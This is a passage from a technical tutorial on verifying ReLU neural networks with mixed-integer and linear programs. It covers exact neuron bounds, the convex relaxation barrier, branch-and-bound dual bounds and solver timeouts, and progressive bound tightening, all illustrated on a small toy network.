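The upper bound $u_j^{(k)}$ is the maximum over the same constraints. For $x_7$ in the toy network, the two bounds are the minimum and maximum of $x_5 - x_6 + 1$ over the small program in the previous section. The neuron's own ReLU does not appear because the bounds are on its input. The big-M constants for layers 1 to $k-1$ are the bounds already computed for those layers.

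Fischetti and Jo use a slightly different pair of objectives. They split each pre-activation into a positive part and a negative part, at most one of which is non-zero, and maximise each in turn. This gives every constant the big-M encoding needs, but less information about stable neurons. The negative part of $x_7$ is always 0, so maximising it shows only that $x_7 \geq 0$, although the true minimum is 1. The difference matters when a later calculation uses the bound on $x_7$.

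### What the program can leave out

The program stops just before layer $k$'s ReLUs. Evaluating the remaining layers extends any feasible assignment to the earlier layers, so the remaining layers' constraints exclude no value of $z_j^{(k)}$. The same holds for the other neurons of layer $k$. Fischetti and Jo therefore delete the later layers and the other neurons of layer $k$ before each solve. In a ten-layer network, the program for a neuron in the second hidden layer contains binary variables for the first hidden layer only.

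Similarly, the constraints of deeper layers in the LP relaxation do not shrink the set of values it allows in earlier layers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for relaxations that treat each layer separately. It holds for the triangle because the triangle contains at least one output for every pre-activation between the neuron's bounds.

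This stops being true if a later layer's bounds come from a stronger method. Adding the exact bound $x_7 \geq 1$ to the toy network's LP forces $x_6 \leq x_5$, which removes some spurious values of $x_6$. Later layers also matter if one adds a condition on the final output, for example to keep only inputs that the network labels wrongly. The bounds then hold only for inputs in the region that meet the condition.

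The first layer needs no solver when the input region is a box, because interval arithmetic is already exact there. Tjeng and colleagues use only interval arithmetic for that layer. Other regions can need an LP. Suppose the toy network's inputs must also satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$. Interval arithmetic does not use this constraint and still gives 2 as the upper bound of $x_3$, while an LP gives the exact value, 1. The LP needs no binary variables because a first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the input.

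A layer of $p$ neurons requires $2p$ solves, as Singh and colleagues state. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and a box as its input region, the second layer needs 200 solves with at most 100 binary variables each, and the third needs 200 solves with at most 200 each. The solves within a layer are independent, so they can all run at the same time on different machines. The layers must be processed in order if each is to use the bounds from earlier layers. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, spread the LP version of these problems over a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

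### Why the MILP optimum is exact

If the constants in the encoding are sound, the MILP's minimum is the smallest value the neuron takes in the region. This holds because the program's feasible points are exactly the network's runs on inputs in the region.

At any feasible point, $a^{(0)}$ is an input in $X$. The linear equations determine $z^{(1)}$ from $a^{(0)}$, and by the case analysis in the previous section, the ReLU encoding then allows only $a^{(1)} = \max(0, z^{(1)})$. In the same way, $a^{(1)}$ determines $z^{(2)}$, which determines $a^{(2)}$, and so on up to $z_j^{(k)}$. Every pre-activation and output therefore has the value that the network computes for the input $a^{(0)}$.

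Conversely, take any input in $X$ and run the network on it. Because the constants are sound, the resulting values satisfy every constraint. Hence

$$\{\, z_j^{(k)} : \text{feasible points of the MILP} \,\} \;=\; \{\, z_j^{(k)}(x) : x \in X \,\},$$

and the two sets have the same minimum and maximum. If the region is closed and bounded, as a box is, some input attains each of them, because the network is a continuous function. A solver that finishes returns that input along with the bound, so anyone can run the network on it and compare.

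*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) includes a network small enough to do this check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ between −2 and 2 and $x_2$ between −1 and 3, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. The first-layer pre-activations are $2x_1 + x_2$ and $-3x_1 + 4x_2$. If $p$ and $q$ are their ReLU outputs, the second-layer pre-activations are $4p - 2q$ and $2p + q$. The final value is the second layer's second ReLU output minus twice its first. Interval arithmetic bounds the final value between −56 and 32, and the MILP bounds it between −33 and about 18.9. At the input (2, 1.5), the first layer outputs 5.5 and 0, the second outputs 22 and 11, and the final value is 11 − 44 = −33, so the MILP's lower bound is exact.

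Because inputs correspond to feasible points, finding a feasible solution is also easy, though it can be hard in other MILPs with big-M constraints. Fischetti and Jo observe that any input in the region gives a feasible solution, whereas a random choice of the binary variables may not correspond to any input. However, even a good feasible solution does not give an upper bound on a neuron's maximum output. Fischetti and Jo maximised the output of each hidden neuron in an MNIST network with three hidden layers of eight neurons, letting every pixel range from 0 to 1. With tightened bounds, each problem took less than a second to solve. Their preliminary gradient-based search often failed to find any image that gave the neuron an output above zero, so someone relying on it might have concluded that those neurons were always inactive.

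The exactness proof requires only that the constants $l$ and $u$ of earlier layers be sound. Loose constants therefore do not change the MILP's optimum, but they make the solver slower. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds over all valid images instead of the box around each image, the solver's search grew from an average of about 2 nodes per image to about 650 (a node is one part of the search, bounded by its own LP). The solver also ran out of time on 0.47% of the images.

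An LP's optimum depends on the constants because they determine the upper edge of each triangle. Narrowing an interval puts the new triangle inside the old one, so the LP's bounds improve or stay the same, while widening it can make them worse. Since each layer's LP bounds supply the constants for the next layer, looseness can build up through the network. MILP bounds avoid this build-up as long as the solver solves every problem to optimality.

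### Intervals, LP and MILP on the toy network

The lower bound of $x_7 = x_5 - x_6 + 1$ shows the difference between the three methods. Interval arithmetic gives 0 by combining the smallest $x_5$ with the largest $x_6$.

The LP keeps both tied to the inputs, but it replaces the ReLU of $x_4$ with a triangle whose upper edge is $x_6 \leq (x_4 + 1)/2$. Minimising $x_7$ pushes $x_6$ up to that edge, so the quantity to minimise becomes

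$$x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + 1 \;=\; 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 + 0.5.$$

This is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals 0.5. The LP solution at that input has $x_6 = 0.5$, although $x_4 = 0$ and the real output is 0.

The MILP has two cases. If the neuron is active, $x_7 = 2x_2 + 1$, and if it is inactive, $x_7 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$. Both expressions are at least 1, and $x_7$ equals 1 at the input (0, 0), so its minimum is 1. Since $x_8 = x_7 - 2$, each of the three lower bounds on $x_8$ is 2 less than the corresponding bound on $x_7$.

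Now suppose the known bounds on $x_4$ were [−10, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. These bounds are still sound. The triangle's upper edge becomes $x_6 \leq (x_4 + 10)/11$, and the LP minimises $(10x_1 + 12x_2 + 1)/11$. Its minimum drops from 0.5 to 1/11, about 0.09. In the MILP, the constraint $x_6 \leq x_4 + 1 - \delta$ becomes $x_6 \leq x_4 + 10(1-\delta)$. When $\delta = 1$ this is the same constraint as before, and when $\delta = 0$ the output is 0 in any case, so the MILP's minimum stays at 1.

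| Lower bound | Intervals | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_7$, with $x_4$ in [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_8$, with $x_4$ in [−1, 1] | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| $x_7$, with $x_4$ in [−10, 1] | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

The interval result does not change in the last row because it uses only the upper bound of $x_6$, which is still 1. With the poor bound on $x_4$, the LP loses most of its advantage over interval arithmetic. All three methods give the same upper bounds, 3 for $x_7$ and 1 for $x_8$. Maximising pushes $x_6$ down to a value where the triangle is exact.

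An LP can also be exact when interval bounds are far off. Bunel and colleagues use a network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and the output $y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$. The aim is to prove that $y$ always exceeds −5. Each ReLU output can reach 4, so the interval lower bound is −8, which is too low to prove this. In the LP, the upper edges of the two triangles are $(s+4)/2$ and $(4-s)/2$, which add up to 4. The LP's lower bound is therefore −4, which is exact because the network outputs −4 at the input (2, 2).

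The LP's upper bound is too loose for the maximum of two numbers $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. The maximum can be written as $p + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$ and never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 at $p = q = 1$, so the LP's upper bound is 1.5. Mao and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and others that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

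There is a cheap way to recognise the fortunate cases. The LP solution contains an input, and one can run the real network on it. If the neuron takes the value that the LP reported, some input attains the bound, so the bound is exact and a MILP cannot improve it. In the example from Bunel and colleagues, the network does produce −4 at (2, 2). For $x_7$, the LP reports 0.5 at (0, 0) but the network produces 1, so a better bound may exist. (The test can miss exact bounds, because the LP may have several optimal solutions and return one that is not a real run.)

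### How the bounds travel to the output

Tightening the bounds of $x_7$ and $x_8$ also affects the ranges computed for the final values, $x_{11} = 2x_9 + x_{10} + 1.25$ and $x_{12} = x_9 - x_{10} + 1$. The property to prove is that $x_{11}$ exceeds $x_{12}$ for every input. One way to try to prove this is to compute a range for each and check whether the lower bound of $x_{11}$ is greater than the upper bound of $x_{12}$.

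If we use LPs throughout, the smallest $x_7$ is 0.5 and the output $x_{10}$ can be 0 at the same time, so $x_{11} \geq 1 + 0 + 1.25 = 2.25$. Raising $x_9$ increases $x_{12}$ only until $x_7$ reaches 2. Beyond that, $x_8 = x_7 - 2$ is positive and $x_{10}$ has to rise at the same rate, so the maximum of $x_{12}$ is 3. A lower bound of 2.25 on $x_{11}$ and an upper bound of 3 on $x_{12}$ do not settle the question.

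Singh and colleagues bound $x_7$ and $x_8$ with a MILP and then use an LP only for the last step. With $x_7 \geq 1$, the LP gives $x_{11} \geq 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25$. Since $x_{12}$ is still at most 3, the ranges no longer overlap and the property holds. DeepZ alone gives $x_{11} \geq 1.65$ and $x_{12} \leq 3.6$.

| Bounds on $x_7$ and $x_8$ | Last step | $x_{11}$ at least | $x_{12}$ at most | Do the ranges prove it? |
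|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 1.25 | 4 | No |
| LP | LP | 2.25 | 3 | No |
| MILP | Intervals | 3.25 | 4 | No |
| MILP | LP | 3.25 | 3 | Yes |

The MILP's improvement of 0.5 in the bound on $x_7$ became an improvement of 1 in the bound on $x_{11}$, because $x_9$ has a weight of 2 there. A large weight in a later layer can magnify a small amount of slack in an early bound, so even a small improvement to that bound can be worthwhile.

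An LP can prove this property without a MILP by minimising the margin from the first section, $x_{11} - x_{12} = x_9 + 2x_{10} + 0.25$. The LP minimum is at least 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, which proves the property, and the true minimum is 1.25. Comparing the ranges of $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ gives a looser bound because $x_{11}$ is smallest where $x_7 = 1$ and $x_{12}$ is largest where $x_7$ is 2 or more, and no single input satisfies both conditions.

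### Exact ranges and the reachable set

In the table's third row, the bounds on $x_7$ and $x_8$ are exact, but interval arithmetic still gives only $x_{12} \leq 4$, because separate ranges for each neuron leave out how the neurons vary together.

In the toy network, $x_7 - x_8$ is always 2, so the possible pairs of values form a line segment from (1, −1) to (3, 1). The exact ranges, [1, 3] and [−1, 1], describe the whole box around that segment. The box also contains pairs that the network cannot produce, such as (1, 1), where the difference is 0, and (3, 0). Interval arithmetic gets its value of 4 for $x_{12}$ from (3, 0) or any other pair in the box with $x_7 = 3$ and $x_8 \leq 0$. Tightening the individual ranges cannot exclude these pairs, because both ranges are already exact.

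A MILP for the next layer avoids this problem because it encodes all earlier layers. It keeps the relation between $x_7$ and $x_8$ and uses the ranges only as big-M constants. Solving a MILP for $x_{12}$ gives exactly 3. The LP also keeps the linear relation here, which is why its last step succeeds where interval arithmetic fails.

One might hope to summarise a layer by something better than a box, such as the convex hull of its reachable set. Mao and colleagues construct a network for which even this is too coarse. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the outputs of its first hidden layer are

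$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

When both outputs are positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. When one of them is zero, the other can reach 2. So the layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|v_1 - 1| + |v_2 - 1|$, which has a minimum of 1 over the reachable points but equals 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the reachable points also contains (1, 1), so a relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it considers all the layer's neurons jointly.

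Mao and colleagues also prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together still leaves some networks without exact bounds. Splitting the input region into suitable convex pieces and relaxing the network on each piece gives exact bounds. Branch and bound makes a similar split when it fixes binary variables.

### The convex relaxation barrier

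In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on trained networks by relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Many verifiers at the time used such relaxations and differed in how closely they approached the triangle LP. To find out how much solving that LP exactly could improve these verifiers, Salman and colleagues solved an LP for each bound of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each rival label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

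They compared this "best LP" with three other methods. The first, which they call greedy, is a fast propagation method from Wong and Kolter that approximately solves the same LP. The second is the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour per problem. The third is a gradient-based attack that searches for adversarial examples. The rows below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and all figures are percentages of the test images.

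| Training and $\epsilon$ | Attack succeeds | MILP finds an adversarial example | Unproven by MILP | Unproven by best LP | Unproven by greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For verification by LP, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

Images counted as "unproven" include those that do have adversarial examples. On the network trained with adversarial examples, the best LP left 61.59% of images unproven and the MILP left 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the images, the MILP proved within the hour that the network was robust, which no verifier of the kind under study could have done. Solving the LP exactly gained about 10 percentage points over the greedy method. On the network trained for verification by LP, the MILP settled every image, and the best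 LP came within 3 percentage points of the true figure. How much the relaxation loses therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest $\epsilon$ at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest that the LPs could certify. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained for verification and between 1.5 and 2 for all CIFAR-10 models. The sample is small, and some of the gap may come from the attack, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller $\epsilon$, a weakness that the MILP results in the table do not have.

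Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that switching to the Lagrangian dual, a standard way of bounding a hard optimisation problem by moving its constraints into the objective, does not avoid it. For ReLU networks, the dual of the unrelaxed problem gives the same bound as the triangle LP.

Their measurements no longer describe what verifiers can do. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier with the tighter single-neuron relaxation from the previous section. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts constraints on groups of neurons inside a branch-and-bound search. Such constraints take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* restricts them to a few neurons, which it selects with heuristics originally meant for choosing where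 to branch.

Exact bounds on hidden neurons also avoid the barrier. The barrier applies when the hidden bounds come from the same relaxation as the final answer. Slack then accumulates layer by layer, which Salman and colleagues list among the barrier's causes. In the toy network, the best LP's lower bound for $x_{11}$ is 2.25. With the MILP bounds on $x_7$ and $x_8$, the same triangle relaxation gives 3.25, which is the exact minimum.

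## Stopping the solver early without losing soundness

The MILP optimum is an exact neuron bound, but proving that a solution is optimal can take too long. Singh and colleagues point out that one can set a time limit instead. When the solver stops, it provides a lower and an upper limit on the optimum, only one of which is a sound bound on the neuron. To tell which one, we need to know how the solver searches.

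### Branch and bound

MILP solvers generally use branch and bound, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming* describes for a minimisation. The solver lets the binary variables take fractional values and solves the resulting LP, called the root relaxation. If every binary variable is 0 or 1 in the LP solution, that solution is also optimal for the MILP and the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable $\delta$ with a fractional value and splits the problem into two copies, one with $\delta = 0$ and one with $\delta = 1$. In a ReLU network, the first copy covers the inputs for which the neuron corresponding to $\delta$ is inactive, and the second covers those for which it is active. The solver then treats each copy in the same way. The copies form a tree of nodes, and the nodes that the solver has not split are the leaves.

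If all binary variables in a node's LP solution are 0 or 1, that solution is feasible for the MILP. The incumbent is the best feasible solution found so far. The solver does not need to split a leaf further if its LP solution is feasible for the MILP or if its LP has no solution. It can also drop a leaf whose LP optimum is no lower than the incumbent's value, because no solution in that leaf can be better than the incumbent. This step, called pruning, is why a search over $n$ binary variables rarely has to visit all $2^n$ combinations.

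When the solver minimises, the dual bound is the lowest LP optimum among the current leaves. If the solver has not yet solved a leaf's LP, it uses the optimum of the leaf's parent node. The gap is the difference between the incumbent's value and the dual bound, and when it reaches zero, the incumbent is optimal. When the solver maximises, the dual bound is the highest LP optimum among the leaves and lies above the incumbent.

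### The search for the minimum of $x_7$

The toy network's $x_7 = x_5 - x_6 + 1$ depends on one binary variable, the $\delta$ in the encoding of $x_6 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4)$. As shown in the previous section, the LP minimum of $x_7$ is 0.5, at the input (0, 0) with $x_6 = 0.5$. The constraints then force $\delta = 0.5$, so the solver has to split on $\delta$.

Each branch is one of the two cases from the previous section. The minimum of $x_7$ is 1 in both branches, reached at (0, 0) when $\delta = 0$ and, for instance, at (1, 0) when $\delta = 1$.

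| Stage | LP optimum for $\delta = 0$ | LP optimum for $\delta = 1$ | Incumbent | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root solved | – | – | None | 0.5 |
| One branch solved | 1 | Not solved, 0.5 from the root | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both branches solved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After solving one branch, the solver already has the optimal solution, but the dual bound is still 0.5 because the solver has not yet ruled out a value between 0.5 and 1 in the other branch. If it stopped here, the sound lower bound for $x_7$ would be 0.5.

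### Why the dual bound is sound at every moment

Let $s$ be a feasible solution that attains the true minimum. The root problem contains $s$. Whenever the solver splits a node that contains $s$, the binary variable it splits on is either 0 or 1 in $s$, so one of the two copies contains $s$. Some leaf therefore always contains $s$. That leaf's LP allows $s$, so its optimum is no higher than the true minimum. The dual bound is the lowest optimum over all leaves, so it is also no higher than the true minimum. If the solver has not yet solved that leaf's LP, the same argument applies to its parent node, whose LP also allows $s$.

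The argument does not require the solver to have found $s$ or any other feasible solution. A pruned leaf contains nothing better than the incumbent, so the argument still holds if the solver deletes the leaf to save memory, provided that the solver never reports a dual bound above the incumbent's value.

Real solvers also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude fractional LP solutions but no feasible solution of the MILP. Since $s$ satisfies all of them, the dual bound remains sound. In the toy problem, the single cutting plane $x_6 \leq x_1$ is enough to find the solution without any split. It holds for every input because $x_6 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and neither input is negative, and it belongs to the family that Anderson and colleagues derived. Adding it to the root LP gives $x_7 = x_1 + x_2 - x_6 + 1 \geq x_2 + 1 \geq 1$, so the root relaxation yields the exact bound.

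Splitting a node adds a constraint to each copy, so neither copy can have a lower LP optimum than the original. The dual bound therefore never falls during the search. Once the solver has solved the root relaxation, stopping early makes the bound less accurate, but never worse than the bound from the LP with the same constants. Extra time may still improve the bound only slightly, since the dual bound rises only when the solver has processed every leaf with the lowest value. Liao and colleagues warn that with hundreds of unstable neurons, the bounds from a full MILP are generally inaccurate even with a powerful commercial solver.

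### A search with pruning

The search for $x_7$ is too short to show pruning, so the example here is the small network from Marzari and colleagues in the previous section. Its three unstable neurons are the two in its first layer, with outputs $p$ and $q$, and one in its second layer, with output $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(4p - 2q)$. The final value is $2p + q - 2r$, and its exact minimum is −33.

With interval bounds as constants, the root LP has an optimum of about −40.69 at the input (2, 1.5). There, the relaxation allows $p$ to be 6.125 instead of its true value, 5.5. The network's true value at this input, −33, can serve as the first incumbent.

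| Step | LP optima of the new leaves | Dual bound | Incumbent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −40.69 | −40.69 | −33 | 7.69 |
| Split on $r$ | Inactive: 0 (pruned). Active: −36.75 | −36.75 | −33 | 3.75 |
| Split the active leaf on $p$ | Inactive: 0 (pruned). Active: −33 | −33 | −33 | 0 |

If $r$ is inactive, the final value is $2p + q$, which cannot be negative, so the solver discards that half of the problem immediately. The same happens when $p$ is inactive. The solver finds the exact lower bound after five LPs. It never has to split on $q$, because the objective pushes $q$ down to its true value. Stopping the search after the first split would give a sound lower bound of −36.75, which is 3.75 below the exact value but much closer than the −56 from interval arithmetic.

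### Reading the right number

Suppose a solver reaches its time limit while minimising $x_7$, and its incumbent, the best solution found so far, is the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$. This input gives $x_5 = 1.5$ and $x_6 = 0.5$, so $x_7 = 2$. The value 2 is not a valid lower bound on $x_7$, because the input $(0, 0)$ gives $x_7 = 1$.

The same mistake has worse consequences for $x_8 = x_7 - 2$, which is 0 at that incumbent. Anyone who recorded 0 as its lower bound would treat the neuron as stable and replace its ReLU with $x_{10} = x_8$. The output $x_{12} = x_9 - x_{10} + 1$ would then equal $x_7 - x_8 + 1 = 3$ for every input, but the real network outputs 2 at (0, 0).

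The incumbent is the neuron's value on one input, but a bound must hold for all inputs. When the solver minimises, the incumbent is therefore at or above the exact lower bound, and the dual bound is at or below it. When the solver maximises, the incumbent is at or below the exact upper bound, and the dual bound is at or above it.

According to Gurobi's *Attribute Types*, the attribute `ObjBound` holds the best available bound on the objective, a lower bound for minimisation and an upper bound for maximisation. `ObjVal` holds the value of the current solution. In HiGHS, an open-source solver, the corresponding fields are `mip_dual_bound` and `objective_function_value`. The HiGHS documentation describes `objective_function_value` as the optimal value, which is misleading when the solver stops early with only an incumbent.

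| Quantity | Gurobi | HiGHS | When minimising $z$ | When maximising $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bound | `ObjBound` | `mip_dual_bound` | Sound lower bound on $z$ | Sound upper bound on $z$ |
| Incumbent's value | `ObjVal` | `objective_function_value` | Not a lower bound | Not an upper bound |

Some programs maximise $z$ by minimising $-z$. The solver then returns a lower bound on $-z$, which must be negated to give an upper bound on $z$. For example, a dual bound of −3.2 for the minimum of $-z$ means that $z$ is at most 3.2.

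The dual bound is the better value to use even when the solver reports an optimal solution. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that the solver also terminates when the relative gap falls below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and an incumbent of −50, the true minimum could be as low as −50.005. Recording −50 would give a slightly unsound bound, while the dual bound allows for the remaining gap. Both numbers are still subject to rounding errors.

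### What to do after a timeout

Let $[l, u]$ be the neuron's sound bounds from an earlier method, such as interval arithmetic or an LP. After each of the two solves, whether or not the solver finished:

1. Read the dual bound, $d_{\min}$ from the minimisation and $d_{\max}$ from the maximisation.
2. Replace $l$ with $\max(l, d_{\min})$ and $u$ with $\min(u, d_{\max})$.
3. If a solve returned no dual bound, or an infinite one, keep the earlier bound on that side.

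Intersecting the old and new bounds is sound because every value the neuron can take satisfies both. It is also useful because the dual bound after a timeout can be looser than the existing bound. Suppose an earlier method has established $x_7 \geq 0.5$, but the MILP uses the loose bounds [−10, 1] for $x_4$. As the previous section showed, the root relaxation then gives a lower bound of only 0.09. If the solver stops there, taking the larger of the two lower bounds keeps 0.5 instead of replacing it with 0.09.

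A program that automates these steps should handle missing values explicitly, because reading an unavailable attribute in Gurobi produces an error (*Model Attributes*). If the solver has not found a feasible solution, `SolCount`, the number of stored solutions, is zero. A dual bound may still exist in that case, and it is just as sound as any other.

The neuron now has a sound interval that may not be exact, and the next layer's program can use it unchanged. A MILP needs only sound constants, so a timeout in one layer does not prevent exact bounds in the next. However, the solves there are slower and may also time out.

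Two outcomes indicate an error rather than a lack of time. Every input in the region gives a feasible solution, so the solver should never report that the program is infeasible. If it does, an earlier bound is probably unsound and has excluded real behaviour of the network. If intersecting bounds gives a lower bound that exceeds the upper one, at least one of the bounds is wrong.

With a time limit, the same solve can end with different bounds on different runs, depending on how busy the machine is. All of these bounds are sound, but a proof that succeeds on one run might fail on another. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* also lists a work limit, which caps computation in units of very roughly one second on a single processor thread. The same model with the same settings on the same hardware always uses the same amount of work, so a work limit is better when bounds must be reproducible.

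### What the incumbent is good for

The incumbent is not a bound on the neuron, but it limits how loose the dual bound can be, because the exact lower bound lies between the two. In the search for $x_7$, with one branch solved, the dual bound is 0.5 and the incumbent is 1, so the dual bound is at most 0.5 too low. With the incumbent of 2 from the input (1, 0.5), the guarantee would be only that it is at most 1.5 too low. When the gap is small, more computation on this neuron would improve the bound only slightly.

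A large gap is harder to interpret, because it can come from a loose dual bound, a suboptimal incumbent, or both. In the search with pruning, the incumbent was optimal from the start, so the whole gap of 7.69 came from the dual bound. On another neuron, the dual bound might be exact while the solver has yet to find an input that attains it.

A gradient-based search, for example, can find an incumbent with little computation. Gurobi accepts it as a starting point through the `Start` attribute. According to Gurobi, better incumbents also speed up the solver by letting it prune more leaves.

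To test robustness, the solver minimises the margin over a rival label. An incumbent with a negative margin is an adversarial example, which is enough to disprove robustness and can be confirmed by running the network on it. If the solver stops with a negative dual bound and a positive incumbent, robustness remains undecided.

### Stopping at a set gap

Instead of a time limit, one can tell the solver to stop once the bound is accurate enough. The usual criterion is the relative gap, which Gurobi defines as

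$$\frac{|\text{dual bound} - \text{incumbent}|}{|\text{incumbent}|}.$$

This is a poor measure for neuron bounds because pre-activations are often close to zero. For example, when the solver minimises $x_8$, the dual bound at the root is −1.5. On inputs with $x_1 \geq x_2$, $x_8$ equals $2x_2 - 1$, so the solver might find the following incumbents in turn while the dual bound is still −1.5.

| Input | Incumbent | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
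|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.75) | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0.55) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | Infinite |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The incumbent improves at every step and the absolute gap shrinks, but the relative gap first rises from 4 to infinity and then drops to 0.5. Gurobi mentions this behaviour when the incumbent and the dual bound have opposite signs. Opposite signs are common for unstable neurons, because their exact lower bound is negative but many inputs give positive values.

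The absolute gap, which Gurobi controls with `MIPGapAbs`, avoids the problem. If the solver stops at an absolute gap of 0.01, the dual bound is at most 0.01 from the exact bound. The user can set the gap according to how much slack the later layers tolerate. If the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by a weight of 20, slack of 0.01 in the neuron's bound can add up to 0.2 of slack there, so that neuron may need a smaller gap than one with small outgoing weights. The default in Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* is $10^{-10}$, far stricter than most neuron bounds need.

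### Stopping once the sign is settled

Often the main purpose of a bound is to find out whether the neuron is stable. If the dual bound of a minimisation is positive, the neuron is active for every input in the region, whatever its exact minimum. In the search for $x_7$, this happens at the root, where the dual bound is already 0.5. Similarly, a negative dual bound in a maximisation proves the neuron is always inactive.

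Gurobi's `BestBdStop` parameter stops the search as soon as the dual bound reaches a chosen value. Gurobi advises including a small tolerance, because rounding could otherwise keep the solver running after it has in effect reached the target. For a minimisation, a slightly positive target is safer than exactly 0, because the dual bound is still positive if the solver stops a little short of the target.

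The search can also stop if the solver finds an incumbent with a negative pre-activation while minimising, because the neuron then cannot be always active. The parameter `BestObjStop` sets this stopping condition. A negative value on one input and a positive value on another prove that the neuron is unstable. For $x_8$, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give −1 and 1, so two runs of the network show that it is unstable without a solver. Tighter bounds can still shrink an unstable neuron's triangle, but they cannot remove its binary variable.

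Stopping once the sign is known saves time but loses accuracy that later layers could use. A lower bound of 0.5 is enough to show that $x_7$ is stable, but the final value $x_{11}$ depends on how small $x_7$ can be. In the previous section, the LP's lower bound for $x_{11}$ was 2.25 with $x_7 \geq 0.5$ and 3.25 with $x_7 \geq 1$, and only the second was high enough to prove the property from the two ranges.

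The LP needs the tighter bound as a separate constraint. An unstable neuron's bounds appear as constants in its big-M inequalities, but a stable neuron's equation has no such constants, so a program that only updates the big-M constants would discard the improvement for stable neurons.

Singh and colleagues therefore refine $x_7$ in their example even though DeepZ has already shown that it is positive. Its ReLU adds no error, but it passes on any error already in the bounds on $x_7$. They skip neurons that are provably never positive, because such a neuron outputs zero however negative its pre-activation is. It therefore makes sense to stop the solver once it proves that a neuron is inactive, but for active neurons it is worth continuing if the later layers rely on LPs or interval arithmetic.

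## Choosing which neurons get the expensive computation

Even with a time limit on each solve, the total time can be long when there are many neurons to bound. With 500 neurons, two solves per neuron and a limit of 20 seconds per solve, the bounds for one image could take more than five and a half hours if the solves run one after another. Much of that time is unnecessary, because quickly computed bounds already show that some neurons are stable, and others have so little influence on the output that better bounds would hardly matter.

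### Cheap bounds first

Tjeng and colleagues bound each neuron with a list of procedures ordered from the fastest to the slowest, for instance interval arithmetic, then an LP, then a MILP. They call this progressive bound tightening. For one neuron it works as follows:

1. Start with $l = -\infty$ and $u = \infty$.
2. Compute an upper bound with the next procedure on the list and keep it if it is smaller than $u$. If $u \leq 0$, return $[l, u]$, because the neuron is always inactive.
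3. Compute a lower bound with the same procedure and keep it if it is larger than $l$. If $l \geq 0$, return $[l, u]$, because the neuron is always active.
4. If the list has another procedure, go back to step 2 with it. Otherwise return $[l, u]$ and treat the neuron as unstable.

The early returns work because a ReLU's encoding stops improving once one of its bounds has reached zero.

In the toy network, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 and a lower bound of 0 for $x_7$, so the procedure returns without solving an LP. For $x_8$, the interval bounds are 1 and −2, so the procedure solves two LPs, which give 1 and −1.5. A MILP would raise the lower bound to −1, but $x_8$ would still be unstable.

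The early return loses some accuracy, as does stopping a solver once the sign is settled. Here, the early return leaves the lower bound of $x_7$ at 0 instead of the LP's 0.5. A later LP that contains the equations for $x_7$ does not need the better bound, but interval arithmetic in the next layer would.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters only for the slow procedures. Computing the upper bound first saves a solve whenever the neuron turns out to be inactive, but the opposite order would save more solves in a network with mostly active neurons. A simple alternative is to start with whichever known bound is closer to zero.

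Tjeng and colleagues measured the time saved on an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be provably robust, at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The LP was the last bounding method on their list. Computing the bounds took an average of 3.44 seconds per image, compared with 7.66 seconds when they used LPs from the start. The final MILP then took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds, and the solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes in both cases, so computing the bounds faster did not make the final problem harder.

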